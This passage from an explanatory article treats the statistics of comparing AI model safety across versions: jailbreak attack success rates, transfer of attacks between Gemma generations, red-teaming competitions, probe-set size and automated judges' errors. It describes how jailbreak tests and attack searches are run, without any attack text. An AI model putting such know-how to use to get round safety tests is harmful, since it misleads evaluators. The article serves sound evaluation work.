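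The effect can't be extreme here, because even GPT-5.1 gave acceptable replies in more than 90% of cases on average. OpenAI also reruns the older models for each new table and warns against comparing scores from different cards, which corrects for chance in the original failures. But at least some of the difficult cases came from the older models, and none came from the newest. This bias favors the newest model, so it can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on gore.

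### Choosing a release on the same test

Developers save many checkpoints, or intermediate states of a model, during training and choose one to release. If they pick the checkpoint with the lowest ASR on a set of probes and then publish that ASR, luck again makes the new version look safer than it is.

Suppose four checkpoints all have a true ASR of 10%, and the developer tests each with 200 probes. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the four measured rates will average about 7.8%, and the lowest of sixteen about 6.2%. The gap below 10% would usually be smaller in practice, because checkpoints tested on the same probes share some of their errors.

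Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of bias in a related setting. They had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for classifying text or solving arithmetic problems. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction on a small test set. They used the same test set in every round and measured true accuracy on 600 other questions that played no part in the choice.

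In Hu and Tang's experiments, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the true accuracy when the test set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when the set had 256. In one series of runs on sorting customers' banking queries, the score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while the true accuracy fell by 0.6. Hu and Tang studied instructions rather than checkpoints, and none of their tasks involved safety, so their figures can't be used as estimates for system cards. But the same statistical bias arises whenever someone uses a test to pick the best of several candidates and then reports the winner's score on that test.

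The remedy is to hold back a second set of probes until the choice is final. A small set makes the comparison fair but not precise. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

### How to test for repair

The developer should rerun the old version alongside the new one, with the same settings and judge, which requires an unchanged copy of the old version. Commercial models can change while keeping the same name. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that after researchers published a set of jailbreaks, the success rate of one type of jailbreak on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. OpenAI's tables use the latest versions of its older models, so any repairs since launch would make those models look better and understate the progress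 from one release to the next.

If attacks found on version N fail on version N+1, the developer should also try them on version N−1, which can serve as a control because nobody has trained it against them. The attacks found on Gemma 3 did 31 points worse on Gemma 4 than on Gemma 3, but only about 2 to 6 points worse on Gemma 4 than on Gemma 1. The smaller gap is a fairer measure of any special protection in Gemma 4, though it may also reflect a difference in the two versions' general resistance to attack.

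Using attacks developed mainly against other models also avoids favoring either version. Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, and 16% of the attacks worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at a disadvantage because it was one of the original targets. But at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks came from it, since the researchers took no more than nine per model in each of the 41 scenarios. Even if all 369 had worked again, about 36% of the others would have worked on it, still more than twice the newer model's rate. Absence from the competition doesn't always make a model look safer, either. The attacks worked slightly more often on a variant of Kimi K2 that had not taken part (35%) than on the one that had (30%).

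The Gray Swan test of Astra has a similar strength. Its 1,810 attacks came from competitions in the first months of 2026, before OpenAI released either GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% is therefore unlikely to have occurred because the attacks were chosen for having worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

To test whether a fix protects against unfamiliar attacks, the developer has to keep whole families of attacks out of training. In Gray Swan's competition, one person submitted 63 nearly identical entries using the most successful template. A random split would put copies in both the training data and the test, and the model could pass by memorizing them. For sets like Astra's, where half of the attacks are unfamiliar, the most useful result is a separate score for each half, because a model that has learned only the style of its training attacks will do much worse on the unfamiliar half.

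Keeping test items private matters for the same reason. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for 78 models, keeps its items private so that they don't end up in training data. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues published their testing software but only 95 of the attacks, none of which had worked on any closed model. They gave each participating company all the attacks on its own models to help fix them. That is a good use of the data, but a company that trains on those attacks can no longer use them to test whether its models resist new ones. Private collections also go out of date as attackers change their methods, and the researchers plan new competitions every quarter.

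Fresh red-teaming avoids most of these problems because people choose their attacks for each version. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. A developer who entered the old and new versions in the same round would get a fair comparison.

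A new search for attacks also has to be run more than once, even when it is automated. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an automatic search that ran three times on the same unprotected model. The lists of harmful requests that got through in each run had an average correlation of only 0.62, where 1 would mean identical lists and 0 no more overlap than chance. Most of this variation came from the search itself rather than from inconsistent judging, since two sets of judgments on identical replies had a correlation of 0.93.

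Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how much results vary between complete runs, and treating differences as only descriptive when nobody has measured that variation. Mitra's three searches against Gemma 2 had success rates from 9.7% to 30.6%, while those against Gemma 3 ranged from 32.9% to 35.2%. With one search per model, Gemma 3 could have looked about as vulnerable as Gemma 2 or more than three times as vulnerable.

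## How much a small, hand-picked set of prompts can show

A developer who runs the same probes on both versions, with the same judge, still has to decide whether a small difference means anything. Many probe sets have only a hundred or so entries, chosen for being difficult. The small number makes the measured rate imprecise, which adding more probes would fix. But because the probes aren't a random sample of anything, the rate applies only to that set, and adding more of the same kind doesn't change that. *Comparison requires valid measurement* makes a similar distinction between reliability and validity, and warns that confidence intervals and significance tests deal only with reliability.

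Most of the standard methods assume random sampling. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. He recommends comparing models question by question, allowing for groups of related questions, and calculating in advance how many questions are needed. This advice is sound for red-teaming too, but when somebody has kept a probe because it caused trouble, it is hard to say what population it represents.

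### A fall from 12 failures to 7

Suppose a developer runs 100 probes once on each version, with these results.

| | New version harmless | New version harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version harmless | 84 | 4 | 88 |
| Old version harmful | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The attack success rate (ASR) falls from 12% to 7%, and a system card could truthfully call this a 42% reduction. McNemar's test uses only the 13 probes on which the versions disagree, nine that the new version fixed and four that it newly failed. In the exact form of the test, the *p*-value is the chance that 13 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly:

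*p* = 2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286 + 715) ÷ 2¹³ ≈ 0.27

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting zero, one, two, three or four heads. If the two versions were equally vulnerable to every probe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time. The usual standard for statistical significance is 5%, and 13 changed verdicts would have to split at least 11 to 2 to meet it.

The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 12, so the test doesn't settle whether the new version is better. Similarly, a developer who finds four newly broken probes and reports "no significant regression" may have used too few probes to detect a regression.

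Now suppose the developer uses 1,000 probes and the proportions stay the same, with 90 fixed and 40 newly broken. The *p*-value drops below 0.0001, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But whether users will see fewer harmful outputs depends on how often they send each kind of request, which even 10,000 probes written by the same people wouldn't reveal. If each of the 40 newly broken requests is more than 2.25 times as common in real use as each of the 90 repaired ones, the new version will produce more harmful outputs than the old one.

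### How many probes a comparison needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For two separate random samples, the number of probes needed per version is approximately

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true rates and *p̄* is their average. The constant 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 sets the power at 80%.

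| True ASR, old → new | Probes needed per version |
|---|---|
| 40% → 10% | 32 |
| 10% → 5% | 435 |
| 2% → 1% | 2,319 |

A small set of prompts is enough to detect a large change in how often a model responds harmfully. Detecting that an already low rate has halved takes far more prompts than most hand-written sets contain. With 100 prompts per version, if the true rate fell from 10% to 5%, the measured difference would be statistically significant only about 27% of the time.

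Running the same probes on both versions usually helps, because some probes are harder than others and pairing removes that variation. How much it helps depends on how many verdicts change in each direction. For a fall from 12% to 7%, separate samples would need 539 probes per version. Paired probes would need about 406 if verdicts changed as often as in the example, but only 218 if the new version fixed six in every hundred and broke one. Nobody else can run the paired test from the two percentages alone, so the developer has to publish how many probes the new version fixed and how many it broke.

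### No failures at all

If a new version's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* random probes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. A version that passes 100 random probes could therefore still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, and one that passes 30 could have a rate of up to about 10%.

The limit can be wrong in either direction when the probes are hand-picked. A model that passes 100 prompts may fail on far fewer than 3% of ordinary prompts if those 100 were exceptionally hard, or on far more than 3% of new attacks if the 100 were attacks its developer already knew. GPT-5.5, for example, had a perfect score on known attacks but could still be broken.

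NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* tests chatbots on ten false stories in the news, with three prompts for each. The Decoder reports that Perplexity debunked all of them in August 2024 but repeated false claims almost half the time a year later. The rule of three would have put its 2024 failure rate below about 10%. If the three prompts about a story always succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent results, and the limit rises to 26%. Neither limit applied to the next year's score, because both the chatbot and the stories had changed by then.

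### Probes that resemble one another

The three prompts about each news story are an example of clustering. Probes by one author tend to share a style and a favourite trick, so if one fails, the others probably will too. The correlation between results within a cluster, written ρ (rho), is 0 if the author makes no difference and 1 if all of an author's probes give the same result. With *m* probes per author, the effective number of probes is

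*n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If ten authors write ten probes each and ρ is 0.2, the 100 probes carry as much information as 100 ÷ 2.8, or about 36, independent ones. The margin of error on a 10% ASR grows from about 6 percentage points to about 10. Recruiting more authors helps, but more probes from the same ten soon add little, because the effective number stays below 50 however many they write. In the crowdworker study by Ganguli and colleagues, a small minority of workers made most of the attacks, so the data carry less information than the same number of independent attacks would.

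When both versions get the same probes, the clustering that matters is in the changes between versions, which may not cluster the way failures do. One author's probes may all be hard for both versions, and comparing results probe by probe removes the effect of that shared difficulty. But if retraining happens to block that author's favourite trick, ten "fixed" probes may reflect a single repair.

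### Running the same test again

Random variation in a model's replies adds to the uncertainty. Suppose 20 of the 100 probes each work 60% of the time and the other 80 never work. The expected ASR is 12%, but two runs on the same model would give different results on about ten probes, and their failure totals would differ by at least five roughly 15% of the time. Many of the nine apparent repairs and four apparent new faults could therefore be random variation. Running every probe ten times and averaging would cut the standard error of each ASR from 2.2 percentage points to 0.7.

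McNemar's test already allows for this variation, so it remains valid with hand-picked probes if the conclusion is only about those probes. It then tests whether each probe is as likely to work on one version as on the other. Clustering by author matters only if someone wants to generalize to probes that other people might write.

When an automated search finds the attacks, the whole search has to be repeated, and using more prompts within each search is no substitute. A permutation test calculates what share of the possible ways to divide the search results between the two versions would produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if every search against one version did better than every search against the other, that division and its mirror image would make up 2 of the 20, so *p* can't be lower than 0.10. This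 is why Mitra, with three searches per Gemma model, doesn't claim statistical significance. The *p*-values of about 0.03 in the study's first version came from a rounding problem in the code.

Mitra recommends at least five searches per model. Four would be enough only if the two models' results didn't overlap at all, which would give a p-value of 0.029 (2 of the 70 possible divisions). With five, the lowest possible p-value is 0.008, which leaves room for a little overlap.

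### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 120 prompts

In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful responses and GPT-4o gave 52. Landymore wrote in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that it was "official" that the newer model was worse.

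The rates are 52.5% and 43.3%, a difference of 9.2 points. Treating the two sets of responses as separate random samples gives a standard error of

√(0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.064

and a 95% confidence interval from −3.4 to 21.8 points. On this calculation GPT-5 could be much worse than GPT-4o or slightly better.

Because both models received the same prompts, a paired test would be more appropriate, but it requires the number of prompts that changed in each direction. The totals show only that GPT-5 newly failed on 11 more prompts than it fixed. If it fixed none of GPT-4o's 52 failures and added 11, *p* is about 0.001. If it fixed seven and added 18, *p* is 0.043, and if it fixed eight and added 19, *p* is 0.052. The result is therefore statistically significant if GPT-5 fixed seven or fewer of those failures, and not if it fixed more. Anyone with CCDH's list of verdicts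 could check this quickly.

Another difference that CCDH found is large enough to interpret without such caution. According to Quinn, GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. Even if clustering reduced the 120 prompts to 43 effective ones, the margin of error on that 90-point difference would be only about 9 points. The behaviour on these prompts certainly changed, though this result doesn't establish whether such encouragement is harmful.

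Ford and colleagues' study also gives some outside support for the smaller difference. It used a separately written and quite different set of prompts, and GPT-5 again had a higher share of harmful ratings than GPT-4o, so the result is less likely to depend on one team's choice of prompts. The agreement is only partial, though, because the more serious ratings became rarer in that study.

CCDH published a follow-up in November 2026. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that 41% of 120 initial prompts got harmful responses. These prompts came from four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, in a product with added protections for teenagers, so the difference between this figure and the 53% for GPT-5 is not evidence that ChatGPT improved. The follow-up's more widely quoted figure of 82% is twice as high because it also counts attempts to get round the safeguards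 on prompts that had at first received harmless answers.

### NewsGuard's yearly comparison

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has a different problem because it changes its set of prompts with every audit. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. If the 300 responses in each audit were independent, the 17-point rise would have a confidence interval from 10 to 24 points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain it.

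The responses aren't independent, because all the chatbots answer questions about the same ten claims. Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025) describes a claim from June 2025 that flight data showed a Chinese military plane entering Iran. Generally reliable newspapers had published it, and six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact. With ten chatbots and three prompts, each claim has 30 responses. If the correlation ρ were again 0.2, the 300 responses would give about as much information as 44 independent ones, and the interval would run from −1 to 35 points. The true correlation may be lower, but any interval based on ten claims a year is rough.

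Other audits show how much the starting point matters. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the counts for the first audit, which the table dates to July 2024, when the monitor launched.

| Audit | Chatbots | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
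| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The rate of false claims fell by 12 points between the first two audits. Random variation among 300 independent responses would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. Ten chatbots also seem unlikely to have improved that much in a month and then lost the improvement. It is more likely that the August claims were easier. The rates for July 2024 and June 2025 were almost the same. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate for January 2026 at just over 28%, again with 11 chatbots.

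The share of claims that the chatbots debunked rose in every audit in the table. NewsGuard (2025) reports that a broader fail rate, which includes refusals to answer, fell from 49% to 35%, although the subtitle of its press release says that the average "fail rate doubles". NewsGuard attributes these changes to web search, which made the chatbots more willing to answer and exposed them to unreliable sites. Among the questions they answered, the share of false replies rose from about 26% to 35%, which is less than double.

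Asking the August 2024 questions again would not give a fair comparison. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* points out that debunkings and reliable reports appear after a false claim starts to spread, and that chatbots then cite them. Old questions therefore get easier even if the model stays the same. A fair test would put each month's new claims to the old and new versions at the same time.

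In a more recent test, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR and NewsGuard asked 30 questions about 15 stories from Russia, China and Iran. They used neutral and leading questions but left out prompts in which a user deliberately tries to produce misinformation. The improvement on NewsGuard's 65% may be real, but leaving out those prompts could also explain it.

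NewsGuard, which sells red-teaming to AI companies, says its tests have reduced failures by two thirds or more. That would be impressive only if the companies had never seen the claims used in the retest.

### What a hand-picked set can establish

Google objected that questions like those in NPR's test are "rare" and don't represent normal use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* similarly warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent average traffic. Both companies are right that such prompts can't show how often a model fails in normal use, but one failure is enough to prove that a fault exists. In CCDH's follow-up, researchers linked each of the four teenage accounts to a parent's account, and two of the parents received no alert about any of the conversations. This shows that a parent can't rely on the alerts, although four accounts are too few to show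 how often they fail.

A hand-picked probe can also show that a particular fault has gone. The rule of three is valid here because repeated replies to one prompt under fixed settings are random draws from the model. If a probe that used to work fails 100 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 3%. One clean retest proves very little, and even a long run of them applies only to that probe. For example, the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, but other questions about the same false stories may still produce similar failures.

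Finally, a fixed set can show whether a new version does better or worse than the old one on that set. With enough repeated runs, a developer can measure the change as precisely as it likes, and can reasonably refuse to release a version that does worse. The result is most useful when no individual probe has become more likely to draw a harmful response, because then the new version is at least as safe on those probes however often people send each one. If the new version does better on nine probes and worse on four, for example, the developer should publish both numbers and describe the four.

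## What is counted as a harmful output

A judge has to decide which outputs are harmful before anyone can count failures on a set of probes. Changing the judge's rule can change an attack success rate (ASR) more than a new version of the model does. Mitra's study of Google's Gemma models is an unusually clear example because it exists in two versions that apply different rules to the same attacks.

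### Two rules for the same Gemma attacks

The study's first version, *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2026), counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse. In November 2026, Mitra replaced this with a stricter rule that also requires the reply to be harmful.

| What counts as a success | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
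|---|---|---|---|
| Any reply that is not a refusal | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Only a harmful reply that is not a refusal | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

The rates fell by a factor of two to three, but the order of the generations stayed the same. The old rule had overstated harmful successes by a factor of 6 to 16 for attacks replayed on a different generation. The overstatement is probably larger for these attacks because a disguised prompt evolved against one model often confuses another, which then neither refuses nor gives an answer useful to an attacker.

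The results for cybercrime changed most. Under the first rule, these attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every generation, but under the second, the rate for Gemma 4 was about 2%. Gemma 4 had hardly ever refused, but the judge found almost nothing harmful in what it wrote. A developer who had only the first figure would have made cybercrime one of the first things to fix.

The judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, has a harder task under the stricter rule. When Mitra had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model check a sample, it confirmed 34 of 46 harmful labels, or 74%. Overall agreement was much weaker, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no label, a kappa that low means the larger judge also found harm in many replies that the smaller one had labeled harmless. For example, if the smaller judge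 had called half the sample harmful, the larger one must have called about 59% of the other half harmful too. Both judges are language models, and the check doesn't show which of them is right, so the true rates could be higher or lower than the published ones.

### Eight judges and one set of replies

Many red-teaming studies do not develop their own definition of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found that only five did so, while 23 gave no definition. Most of the others took one from earlier work or relied on what their judging model had learned to flag. Fourteen papers checked replies for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so any reply without one could count as a successful attack.

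Wan and colleagues sent 520 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 chat model and to its Llama 3 successor, using an attack that adds optimized text to each request. They applied eight automatic judges to the 1,040 replies, and the first author labelled every reply without seeing the judges' verdicts. For serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a reply counted as harmful if it gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news or insults, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count.

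The last two columns of the table compare each automatic judge with the human labels, which found 48 harmful replies.

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
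| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama 2 and Llama 3 were about equally vulnerable according to the human labels. Llama 3's attack success rate was less than half of Llama 2's when measured with the HarmBench classifier, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When measured with OpenAI's moderation tool, Llama 3's rate was more than twice Llama 2's, and the difference was significant. Someone using only one of these two automated judges could have reported an improvement or a regression, depending on which they chose.

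The two judges made different mistakes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful replies, nearly all of them answers to requests for misinformation. The moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and it evaluates the reply without the request. It flagged 34 harmless replies from Llama 3, 32 of them refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. Such a judge could rate a new version that names the dangerous thing when it refuses as more harmful than one that just apologizes.

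The attack success rate also depends on the score at which an output counts as harmful. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more gave an overall attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5, as some studies do, gave 1.3%.

When harmful replies are rare, high agreement with people is poor evidence that a judge is reliable. A judge that labeled all 1,040 replies harmless would have agreed with the human labels 95% of the time. All eight judges agreed with each other on 928 replies, but 39 of the 48 harmful replies were among the 112 on which they split.

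One person assigned the human labels, and another annotator might have labeled some outputs differently. Wan and colleagues treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth. Large differences appeared whichever judge was used. A second attack, which alters the model itself to suppress refusals, succeeded at least 65% of the time on both models according to every judge. The choice of judge matters most for small differences, such as those between successive releases.

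### The fall in GPT-5.2 Instant's jailbreak score

An apparent rise in harmful outputs can come partly from errors by the automatic judge that scores them. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) includes a test that inserts known jailbreaks into forbidden requests. GPT-5.1 Instant gave acceptable replies 97.6% of the time and its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant, 87.8%, so the failure rate rose fivefold. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to "grader issues", graders being its automatic judges. The rest appeared to be a regression in some cases in the "illicit" category, which covers help with wrongdoing.

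OpenAI does not give the size of either part. If all of GPT-5.1 Instant's failures were genuine, the two versions would be equally safe only if the grader was wrong about four in five of the replies it flagged from GPT-5.2 Instant. If the grader wrongly flagged the same share of replies from both versions, its errors can't explain the rise, because it flagged only 2.4% of the older version's replies in total. Unless OpenAI changed the grader between the two measurements, most of the increase must come from a change in the replies, which may have been more harmful or only harder for the grader to classify correctly.

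Other results for illicit requests are mixed. In the December card, GPT-5.2 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on difficult conversations of this kind without an added jailbreak (82.7% acceptable, against 85.3%). Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) split the category into violent and non-violent requests. In its results, GPT-5.2 Instant did much better than GPT-5.1 Instant on non-violent requests (83.2% against 65.6%) and about the same on violent ones.

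OpenAI also examined failures by hand in a test that combines images with text about self-harm, and again found false alarms. Such checks are useful, but someone who looks only at the replies a grader flagged can find harmless replies marked as harmful, not harmful replies marked as harmless, so the corrections can only raise the score. A developer that checks only the versions with disappointing scores also favours those versions over the ones it didn't check.

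Scores for the same named version can change considerably from one system card to the next. The table shows the share of acceptable replies on graphic violence reported in the March card and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), issued in May.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 85.2% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 78.1% | 86.7% |

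Each release scored worse than the one before in the March card, but GPT-5.3 Instant scored best of the three in the May card. OpenAI had renamed the category "gore" but wrote that the underlying evaluation had not changed. It had described the March regression as having low statistical significance, so part of the reversal may be chance. The models, policies, graders and datasets may also have changed, which is why OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different cards. Neither card explains the reversal, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from the grader.

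Grader errors distort results more when a test allows many attacks. A model passes OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test only if it withstands every attack, and OpenAI notes that when there are many attacks, the grader has to withstand them all too. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent. A model that never gave a harmful reply would still fail about 39% of scenarios with 50 attacks each (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

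### Refusals, usefulness and severity

A model can get a perfect ASR by refusing everything, so Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that also takes harmless requests into account. The company, which benchmarks AI models, tests each model on harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects. The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, giving more weight to the first. This removes the reward for refusing everything, but two versions can get the same score with very different rates, so readers still need to see both rates.

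A newer version can produce more harmful outputs and be more useful at the same time. Suppose two versions receive the same 100 requests, all on sensitive subjects.

| | Refused | Answered harmlessly | Answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| New version | 5 | 87 | 8 |

The ASR doubles from 4% to 8%. But the new version also gives more than twice as many harmless answers, and a slightly smaller share of its answers is harmful (8.4% against 10%). Ford and colleagues found a similar pattern between GPT-4o and GPT-5. Whether the new version is better depends on how much good the 51 extra harmless answers do and how much damage the four extra harmful ones cause, and the ASR doesn't measure either.

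GPT-5.3 Instant may have done worse on some harm tests because it refuses fewer requests. OpenAI presented it as a model with fewer "unnecessary dead ends", and The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports fewer unnecessary refusals. In the March system card, its failure rate on sexual content was 13.4%, up from 7.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant, and it also did worse on self-harm. But its failure rate on non-violent illicit requests fell from 16.8% to 7.9%. OpenAI does not say that answering more requests caused the regressions, and the improvement shows that a model can refuse less overall and still become safer on some subjects.

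Refusal is also a crude training target. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of a technical question about setting off fireworks. OpenAI's o3 gave exact figures in reply to the neutral wording and refused the more suspicious one, although both asked for the same information. The researchers, all at OpenAI, instead rewarded models for being as helpful as possible within the safety policy and penalized more serious violations more heavily. OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. A model trained this way may give an acceptable general answer to a risky question, and a judge that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack would count that answer as harmful.

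The method makes severity especially important when comparing versions. Yuan and colleagues tested o3 and GPT-5 on 620 prompts related to biological risks and had a model rate the severity of the unsafe replies. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, against 14.7% of GPT-5's. To get each model's rate of serious failures, these percentages have to be multiplied by how often it gave an unsafe reply. GPT-5 was also unsafe less often, but even if it had had twice o3's ASR (say, 10% against 5%), it would have had fewer serious failures (about 1.5% of replies against 2.1%).

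Human reviewers supported the result on a different set of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They saw replies from both models in random order without the models' names, and used their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's replies as safe and 85% of o3's, and GPT-5 gave half as many replies they considered clearly unsafe. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. GPT-5's lower failure rate therefore did not come from refusing more, which ASR alone would not have shown.

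### How to judge two versions fairly

The developer should use the same judge for both versions, keeping its underlying model, instructions and cutoff fixed. Fixing the instructions is not enough if the judge is a commercial model that its supplier may update.

A developer sometimes has to change the judge because it has a known fault or because the developer has revised its policy. The developer can then run the new judge on the old version's stored replies. Suppose the old judge labels 12% of those replies harmful and the new judge labels 9% of them harmful, while the new judge labels 7% of the new version's replies harmful. Three points of the apparent five-point fall then come from the change of judge and two from the change of model. Generating fresh replies from the old version would add random variation to this calculation.

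Judges should not know which version wrote a reply. For human judges, the simplest method is to remove the names and shuffle the replies, as Yuan and colleagues did, though this won't help much if one version has a recognizable style. A second judge from another company is a useful check, and Wan and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge to see whether the conclusion holds.

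People should then check a random sample of replies from each version, including replies that the judge passed. Where possible, several people should label each reply, and they need to know its subject. Wan and colleagues found that someone who can tell whether code would work may be unable to spot a false claim about an unfamiliar country.

The human labels give two error rates for the judge: *s*, the share of harmful replies that it catches, and *f*, the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured ASR is then

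measured rate = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this for the true rate, a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, and the measured attack success rate falls from 12% to 8%. Correcting for the judge's errors gives rates of (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.86, or 9.3%, and (0.08 − 0.04) ÷ 0.86, or 4.7%. The true rate therefore fell by half, rather than by the third that was measured.

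The correction is also uncertain, because *s* and *f* are estimated from a limited number of human labels. If the developer tests 1,000 replies per version and people check 100 harmful and 200 harmless replies, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points on each corrected rate. Most of that margin comes from *f*, so when the ASR is low, labelling more harmless replies reduces it more than labelling more harmful ones. The difference between the versions is a little more certain, with a margin of about 3 points, because an error in *f* shifts both rates by nearly the same amount.

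If *s* and *f* are the same for both versions, the judge's errors shrink the measured difference but can't reverse it, as long as *s* is larger than *f*. Errors that differ between versions are more serious because they can reverse it. Suppose the new version's harmful replies are subtler, so the judge catches only 60% of them, and its harmless replies are clearer, so the judge wrongly flags only 1%. The measured 8% then means a true rate of (0.08 − 0.01) ÷ (0.60 − 0.01), or 11.9%. The new version is more harmful than the old one, although its measured ASR is a third lower.

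A reversal of this kind has happened with real data. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had models judge Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to exam questions. Fiedler scored each judge by *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models' biology results, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Exam answers differ from harmful outputs, and successive versions of one model may be more alike than Gemma and Qwen. But retraining often changes how a model refuses and how much detail it gives, so a developer should measure *s* and *f* separately for each version before using one correction for both.

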